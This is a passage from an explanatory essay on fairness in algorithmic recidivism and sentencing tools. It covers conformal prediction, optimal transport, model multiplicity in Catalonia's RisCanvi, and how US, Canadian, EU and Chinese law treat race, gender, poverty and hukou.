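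For a person with a predicted probability of 0.6, the scores are 0.4 for "arrest" and −0.6 for "no arrest". Both are in the range, so the set contains both outcomes and the forecast is undecided. At a predicted probability of 0.3, the set contains only "no arrest", and at 0.8 only "arrest". Among 15 randomly chosen Black offenders, the forecast was undecided for eight, a violent arrest for four and no arrest for three.

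About 95 percent of the sets should contain the true outcome across many people. Berk and Kuchibhotla apply that figure to the forecasts that name a single outcome, which is too optimistic. An undecided set is never wrong because it includes every possible outcome, so all the errors fall on the single-outcome forecasts. If eight in 15 sets are undecided, the rest will be wrong about 11 percent of the time.

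Reweighting hardly moved the range, which the study takes as evidence that the prediction sets were already fair. But Black offenders had higher predicted probabilities of arrest, so even with the same range for everyone, more of them could still receive a set containing only "arrest".

A later version, in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021), changes the predictions by replacing each Black offender's features with those of a white offender before the model calculates a score. The method, optimal transport, pairs offenders from the two groups so that the total change in features is as small as possible. In the paper's illustration, an 18-year-old Black offender with three robbery arrests, the earliest at 14, receives the features of a 20-year-old white offender with one robbery arrest,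 whose first arrest was at 16.

Unlike Johndrow and Lum's adjustment, optimal transport does not change white offenders' scores. Berk and colleagues therefore describe it as making Black offenders as a group better off and white offenders no worse off. That comparison leaves out people who might be harmed if a court releases someone because of a lowered score. Berk and colleagues also give up calibration, since a person's altered features may no longer match their real chance of arrest. They argue that they cannot use error rates to test the method without data from a world with equal policing, but they can test whether the tool gives each forecast to the same share of each group.

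### When equally accurate models disagree

A developer can sometimes reduce disparities without losing accuracy, because many models may predict equally well. But these models can label the same person differently, so that person's label depends on which model the developer happened to choose.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this problem with data from RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They predicted whether a person would return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, which avoids counting arrests that never led to a conviction.

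Their models add up whole-number points for 43 features, and no feature can subtract points. The researchers coded the features so that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score. They first searched for an accurate model. Then, among models whose error was at most one percentage point higher, they looked for the smallest gaps in false positive and false negative rates by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models.

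The models used quite different points but mostly agreed. Two models picked at random gave the same label to a random person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold.

For those people, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score that any of the models gives. A person is then labelled a likely recidivist only if all 78 models give that label. Castillo (2026) summarised the rule as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". The table shows results for 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy averages the share of recidivists and the share of non-recidivists that a model labels correctly.

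| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single points model | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The rule would wrongly label about 200 fewer people as high-risk than the single points model, but it would miss about 77 more recidivists. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that missing them would reduce public safety. They defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and point out that prisoners cannot challenge a score by citing an equally good model they have never seen.

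Some of the gain in accuracy may come from lowering scores in general rather than from using disagreement between models. For the most recent years, the training data included people who had already reoffended but left out those who had not, because their five years were incomplete. As a result, about 55 percent of the people in the training data were recidivists, compared with 29 percent in the test data. Models trained this way predict too much reoffending, so any rule that lowers scores will help. Singh and Castillo compared their rule with combining the models and with choosing one at random, but not with raising the threshold of a single model.

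The rule also depends on how many models the developer includes, since adding one can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a prison service would need to fix the set of models in advance. The evidence that the rule makes results more equal is weaker. Under the rule, the largest gap in false positive rates between groups was 0.5 percentage points in the test data but 14.2 points in the training data. The single points model had a test gap of only 2.5 points.

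### Corrections for language models

Developers can train language models with similar penalties, but the penalty El Kacemi and colleagues tried on European human rights cases did not reduce group differences.

A court that uses a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, but it can edit the case description. Masking Wang's hukou (household registration) would keep the model from using it directly. Li and colleagues' results for older Chinese models suggest that masking doesn't have to make predictions worse. Instructing the model to ignore hukou is easier but less reliable, because the information stays in the text and can still affect the answer.

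The court could also submit both versions of the case and combine the answers. If a model proposes 10 months for a local defendant and 11 for one from another province, averaging gives 10.5 months whichever description is true. Taking the lower answer gives 10, in the spirit of the Catalan rule. Either method would remove the effect of the altered description but require a second query. Any other clues to Wang's origins would remain in both versions.

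## Which personal attributes does the law allow?

Whether the law allows an attribute to be used depends on the attribute, the country and the decision. In the United States, the Supreme Court has condemned treating race as a sign of dangerousness, while a state court has accepted the use of gender in a risk score. Federal law keeps poverty out of the sentencing guidelines but lets judges receive information about it. The European Union's AI Act limits how authorities may predict crime but does not list forbidden attributes.

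### Race as a sign of dangerousness

In 1997 a Texas jury sentenced Duane Buck to death for murder, which it could do only if it found that he was likely to be violent again. His own lawyer had called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who considered several statistical factors, including race. As the Constitutional Law Reporter explains, Quijano concluded that Buck was unlikely to be dangerous, but also testified that Buck was statistically more likely to be violent because he is Black.

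The US Supreme Court ruled for Buck in 2017, writing, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are" (quoted by the National Association for Public Defense). The Court also thought the testimony was powerful partly because it looked like "hard statistical evidence". A score from a computer program could be powerful for the same reason.

The holding is narrower than that language. According to SCOTUSblog's *Buck v. Davis*, the Court held 6–2 that Buck's lawyer had been ineffective. It did not rule on risk tools, although a state that added points for being Black would now have great difficulty defending its formula. The Court also objected to punishing anyone for an "immutable characteristic". Read literally, that phrase would also cover age and sex, which many recidivism tools use.

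### Gender in COMPAS

Seven months before *Buck*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent, and received six years in prison. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk assessment tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis argued that COMPAS took gender into account and that sentencing him on that basis violated his right to due process.

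The court disagreed. It held that considering gender makes the scores more accurate, which helps defendants as well as the courts. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the trial judge relied on gender. Loomis had not claimed an equal protection violation, so the court did not decide whether the scores broke that constitutional rule, which is the one that most directly limits unequal treatment by sex. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2017.

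The accuracy argument depends on how COMPAS uses gender, which the parties disputed because the formula is secret. Loomis believed the tool treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender.

These methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a raw score is higher than 55 percent of men's scores and 75 percent of women's. Under the state's account, a man with that score would get a 6 out of 10 and a woman an 8, even if women with the same raw score reoffend less often. The court accepted the use of gender without deciding whose account of the tool was right, though its reasoning fits Loomis's better than the state's.

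The judgment also restricts every COMPAS score, whatever its inputs. Judges may not use one to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must warn them, among other things, that:

- the company has kept the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
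- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk

However, the court allows judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. This is hard to reconcile with the rule against using it to decide who is imprisoned, because a judge who diverts people with low scores is also deciding to imprison otherwise similar people with higher scores. This seems to be a problem in practice, since judges in Virginia appear to have become harsher towards defendants whom a risk assessment tool did not recommend for diversion.

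### Starr's case against gender and poverty

In a 2014 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, the legal scholar Sonja Starr argued that sentencing tools that use gender or poverty violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Loomis did not make this argument.

For gender, she relied on cases in which the Supreme Court rejected statistical generalisations about men and women, even ones with some basis. *Craig v. Boren* (1976) concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men at 21. The state showed that police had arrested 2 percent of young men and 0.18 percent of young women for drunk driving. The Court struck down the law because being male was a poor guide to who would drive drunk.

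Distinctions based on poverty are harder to challenge, because American courts usually give governments wide freedom to draw economic distinctions. Starr relied on *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), in which Georgia had revoked a man's probation when he could not pay a fine. The state argued that his poverty made him more likely to commit crimes. The Court replied that imprisoning him for this reason would be little more than "punishing a person for his poverty". Starr thinks judges make the same mistake as Georgia when they use a tool that adds points for unemployment.

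She also doubted that the tools achieve enough to justify the distinctions. The tools estimate a person's risk of reoffending, but a judge choosing a sentence needs to know how much a longer term would reduce that risk.

One reply is that ignoring gender treats women unfairly, as Melissa Hamilton argued in a passage the Wisconsin court adopted. Gender also predicts reoffending better than it predicted drunk driving, as the PCRA results for federal offenders showed. But Starr's principle still applies to the many men who are not arrested again, whose risk estimates would rise because of what other men did.

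Defenders of the tools can point out that judges have long considered whether a defendant has a job, and that a score combines employment with many other facts, whereas Bearden went to prison because he could not pay. But Starr's objection to using poverty is stronger if the tool predicts as well without it. A model with only age and earlier convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, and removing socioeconomic inputs from Virginia's tool had no clear effect on recidivism. Gender does seem to improve predictions, so the evidence supports Starr more on poverty than on gender.

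### Instructions to the writers of federal guidelines

Congress gave the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, separate instructions for different attributes. The Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out these instructions.

| Attributes | Instruction to the Commission |
|---|---|
| Race, sex, national origin, creed, socioeconomic status | Guidelines must be "entirely neutral" |
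| Education, vocational skills, employment record, family ties, community ties | Generally inappropriate as reasons for recommending prison or a longer term |
| Age, physical and mental condition, role in the offence, criminal history | Take into account as far as relevant |

A sentencing guideline that added six months to a sentence because the defendant was unemployed would be very hard to justify. Guidelines may add time for earlier convictions, even though Black offenders have longer records on average.

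These instructions bind the Commission, not the judge. A federal judge first calculates the guideline range and then considers the defendant's history and characteristics, using the "widest possible breadth of information". The instructions also do not cover tools outside the guidelines, such as PATTERN, which has separate scales for men and women in federal prisons.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2011) stated that race, sex, national origin, creed, religion and socioeconomic status "are not relevant in the determination of a sentence." In November 2025 the Commission removed this and its other policy statements on personal characteristics. It intended no change in outcomes, and the guidelines had been only advisory since 2005. The Constitution still restricts the use of race and sex but offers less protection against the use of socioeconomic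 status, so the removal may matter more for poor defendants.

### Using statistics to challenge a sentence in California

American defendants usually cannot overturn a sentence by showing a racial disparity. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study of Georgia cases in which people who killed white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those who killed Black victims. The Court upheld McCleskey's death sentence because he had not proved intentional discrimination in his own case.

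California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 removed that requirement for cases in the state's courts. One statistical route concerns charges and convictions, and the other concerns sentences. Under the sentencing route, a defendant must show two things:

1. The defendant's sentence was longer or more severe than those of similarly situated people convicted of the same offence.
2. Courts in the county more often impose longer or more severe sentences on people of the defendant's race, ethnicity or national origin.

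Since a 2022 amendment, the test has been whether the "totality of the evidence demonstrates a significant difference" (quoted in Chien). The prosecution can respond with race-neutral reasons. To get a hearing, the defendant must first show a "substantial likelihood" of a violation, meaning more than a mere possibility but less than a 50 percent chance. If the claim succeeds, the court can reduce the sentence or the conviction.

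*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes software that calculates the statistics for such claims from 95,000 prison records. A simplified comparison might cover people convicted of robbery in one county, some of whom received extra time for having a gun.

| | Extra time | No extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 40 | 40 |
| White defendants | 36 | 84 |

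Half of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants received extra time, so the relative risk is 0.50/0.30, or 1.67. With A and B for the first row, C and D for the second, and N for the total, the chi-square statistic is:

χ² = N(AD − BC)² / [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

Chi-square here is 8.1, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.4 percent of the time if race had no effect. In a county with a quarter as many cases and the same percentages, chi-square falls to 2.0 and the probability rises to 15 percent. Stanford Law School's *Data Disparities and Discrimination* (2025) names small samples as a main difficulty in applying the Act. The amended Act partly addresses this by letting a court find a significant difference without statistical significance.

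Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. If Black defendants have longer records, a prosecutor may argue that only people with similar records are similarly situated. But a longer record can result from heavier policing. The First District Appellate Project's *Impact of AB 256 Racial Justice Act for All on the RJA* (2022) explains that courts must consider whether racial profiling or biased policing contributed to the differences in the data. The same problem makes arrest records an unreliable basis for recidivism tools.

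Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on a statistical claim after a full hearing. Courts denied two of those claims because they rejected the expert's method and wanted examples of people who had been charged differently for similar conduct. In an advocacy brief, the Fred T. Korematsu Center argues that statistics alone should be enough to obtain a hearing. It cites studies in which Black defendants were 2.98 times as likely as similar white defendants to face special circumstances, the allegations that can lead to a death sentence.

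The Act doesn't mention algorithms, but its wording could cover their effects. If judges followed a tool that never used race and Black defendants in the county received longer sentences as a result, a defendant could use those sentences as evidence without proving that anyone intended the disparity. The Act's statistical provisions do not cover disparities by gender or income.

### Tools that Canada had not tested on Indigenous prisoners

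In Canada's leading case, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five assessments that the federal prison service used to estimate his risk of reoffending and to measure psychopathy. One was the Static-99, an earlier version of a tool that Dutch probation officers use for sexual offences. Ewert argued that nobody had shown that the assessments were valid for Indigenous people.

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly in Ewert's favour in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information about offenders is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had not properly investigated those concerns. The Court declared that the service had broken the statute.

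Ewert could enforce the duty to check accuracy without proving that his scores were wrong. But the judges rejected his constitutional claims, including one based on equality, because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. A similar duty to check accuracy would have been useful in the Dutch case, where nobody had tested whether OxRec's errors differed by ethnicity.

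Canada's Criminal Code also requires judges to consider alternatives to prison for all offenders, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". A Canadian sentencing model that excluded all information about Indigenous background would therefore omit circumstances that the judge must consider.

### The EU's limits on predicting crime

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. The Act's introduction lists nationality, birthplace, address and debt among the characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

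The law would prohibit a program from using Wang's age, job and district to label him a likely thief before he had stolen anything, but it could allow a tool that uses the same inputs to help a probation officer assess him after the scooter theft.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid applied this distinction to OxRec and classified the tool as high-risk rather than forbidden. OxRec at first seemed to fall under the ban because it uses personal data to predict offending, but an officer makes the final assessment and also draws on other information. The classification therefore depends on officers using their own judgement. The inspectors saw a danger that officers would trust the tools too readily. They found that final judgements matched the sexual offence tools' results in 82 percent of cases, slightly more often than they matched OxRec's.

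The high-risk category covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. It also covers AI that helps judges "in researching and interpreting facts and the law and in applying the law". A program that proposes a prison term would probably fall into this category.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Developers must examine their data for bias and, under strict conditions, may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct that bias. They therefore have a legal basis for keeping an attribute for audits while withholding it from the model.

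Other laws restrict which attributes can be used. An EU directive on police and criminal justice data forbids profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data, which includes ethnicity but not income or gender. The Dutch probation service removed migration status from OxRec because using it would have conflicted with Article 1 of the Dutch constitution, which prohibits discrimination.

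The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The Act's rules for high-risk systems in policing and justice were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 December 2027. When the rules apply to a new system therefore depends on the amendment's final text.

Public authorities have longer to comply for systems already in use. According to the inspectors, OxRec must meet most of the requirements by 2 August 2030. But an older system can lose this extra time if its design changes significantly after the high-risk rules begin. Retraining OxRec, as the inspectors recommended, might count as such a change.

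### Is a statistical formula AI?

These rules apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, and "may" adapt after deployment.

The weakest argument in the dispute is the probation service's claim that OxRec isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning. Most machine learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them. The inspectors pointed out that the word "may" in the definition of AI makes adaptation optional, and Bijlsma and colleagues agree.

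Whether OxRec infers anything is less clear. The inspectors reasoned that a program had learned OxRec's weights from records of Swedish prisoners whose later offending was known, which is how supervised machine learning works. But the method is Cox regression, which the statistician David Cox developed in the 1970s to study patients' survival.

Bijlsma and colleagues find this reading defensible but not certain. In a Cox regression, people choose the variables and how they combine, and the program calculates only the weights. A neural network can learn combinations from the data, for example that young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. If the Act covers only systems that can learn combinations this way, it does not cover OxRec.

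However, computer scientists routinely classify naive Bayes, a simple method common in spam filters, as machine learning, even though it too only estimates weights within a fixed structure. Bijlsma and colleagues note that the label often depends on the discipline and the purpose. OxRec's purpose is to predict individual outcomes, which fits the Act's definition.

They are more critical of how the inspectors treated the three sexual offence tools. The inspectors excluded these because people had devised their scoring rules, but the rules also came from statistical research. The exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for simple operations, such as sorting customers in a database. If OxRec is AI, the STATIC-99R may be too, at least when software calculates the score, since a form that an officer completes on paper isn't machine-based.

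A broad definition could extend the Act to ordinary statistical formulas in education, finance and medicine. A narrow one would exempt scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though they are used in a field the Act expressly classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines favour the broad reading but are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

A tool's effect matters more to defendants than its method, because neighbourhood can be a proxy for ethnicity in a simple formula as well as in a neural network. The Dutch rules against discrimination apply whether or not OxRec is AI.

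### China: equality and lawful differences

Article 4 of China's Criminal Law states: "The law shall be equally applied to anyone who commits a crime." The constitution prohibits discrimination against any ethnic group and gives women equal rights. Neither text mentions hukou (household registration), but the general rule of equality does not allow a longer sentence merely because a defendant comes from another province.

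The law allows some personal attributes to affect a sentence. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 sentencing guidelines, courts reduce the starting sentence by 10 to 50 percent for offenders aged 16 or 17. If the starting sentence for the scooter theft were ten months, a 17-year-old would get five to nine months before other adjustments, while Wang, at 24, would get no reduction for age. Courts cannot impose the death penalty on a woman who is pregnant at the time of trial, but women get no general reduction.

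Poverty can affect a sentence through a lawful factor. Under the same guidelines, a defendant who compensates the victim and obtains forgiveness can receive a reduction of up to 40 percent. Poor defendants will often find this reduction harder to get. A sentencing model that learned the rule correctly would therefore still tend to predict longer terms for them. If a developer removed compensation from the model, it would omit a factor that the law recognizes.

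Courts also have a legal reason to predict reoffending. Article 72 of the Criminal Law allows them to suspend short sentences if, among other conditions, the offender poses no danger of reoffending and release would not seriously harm the community. Neither condition includes hukou, but a judge who doubts that a migrant will stay in the city may find it easier to deny the suspension.

The Supreme People's Court set out the main rules on AI in Chinese courts in an opinion issued in December 2022. AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Its results are only for reference, judges remain responsible for their decisions, and users can stop using it at any time. The opinion also requires that AI products be free of discrimination and that biased data or models not affect the fairness of a trial.

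It doesn't specify which attributes developers must remove, how large a difference between groups counts as discrimination, or who should test for it. It also encourages systems that warn when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. If past judgments were harsher towards migrants, such a warning could discourage a judge from giving Wang the same sentence as a local.

A later regulation, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, is more specific about attributes. It requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, including when they choose training data. "Region" could cover some bias against people from other provinces. But the measures apply to services offered to the public, so a model that a court built only for its own judges would probably be exempt.

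Chinese law has no counterpart to the statistical claims that California allows. Wang could appeal against his sentence as too severe, but no statute entitles him to a shorter one on the ground that courts in the city give migrants longer terms on average.
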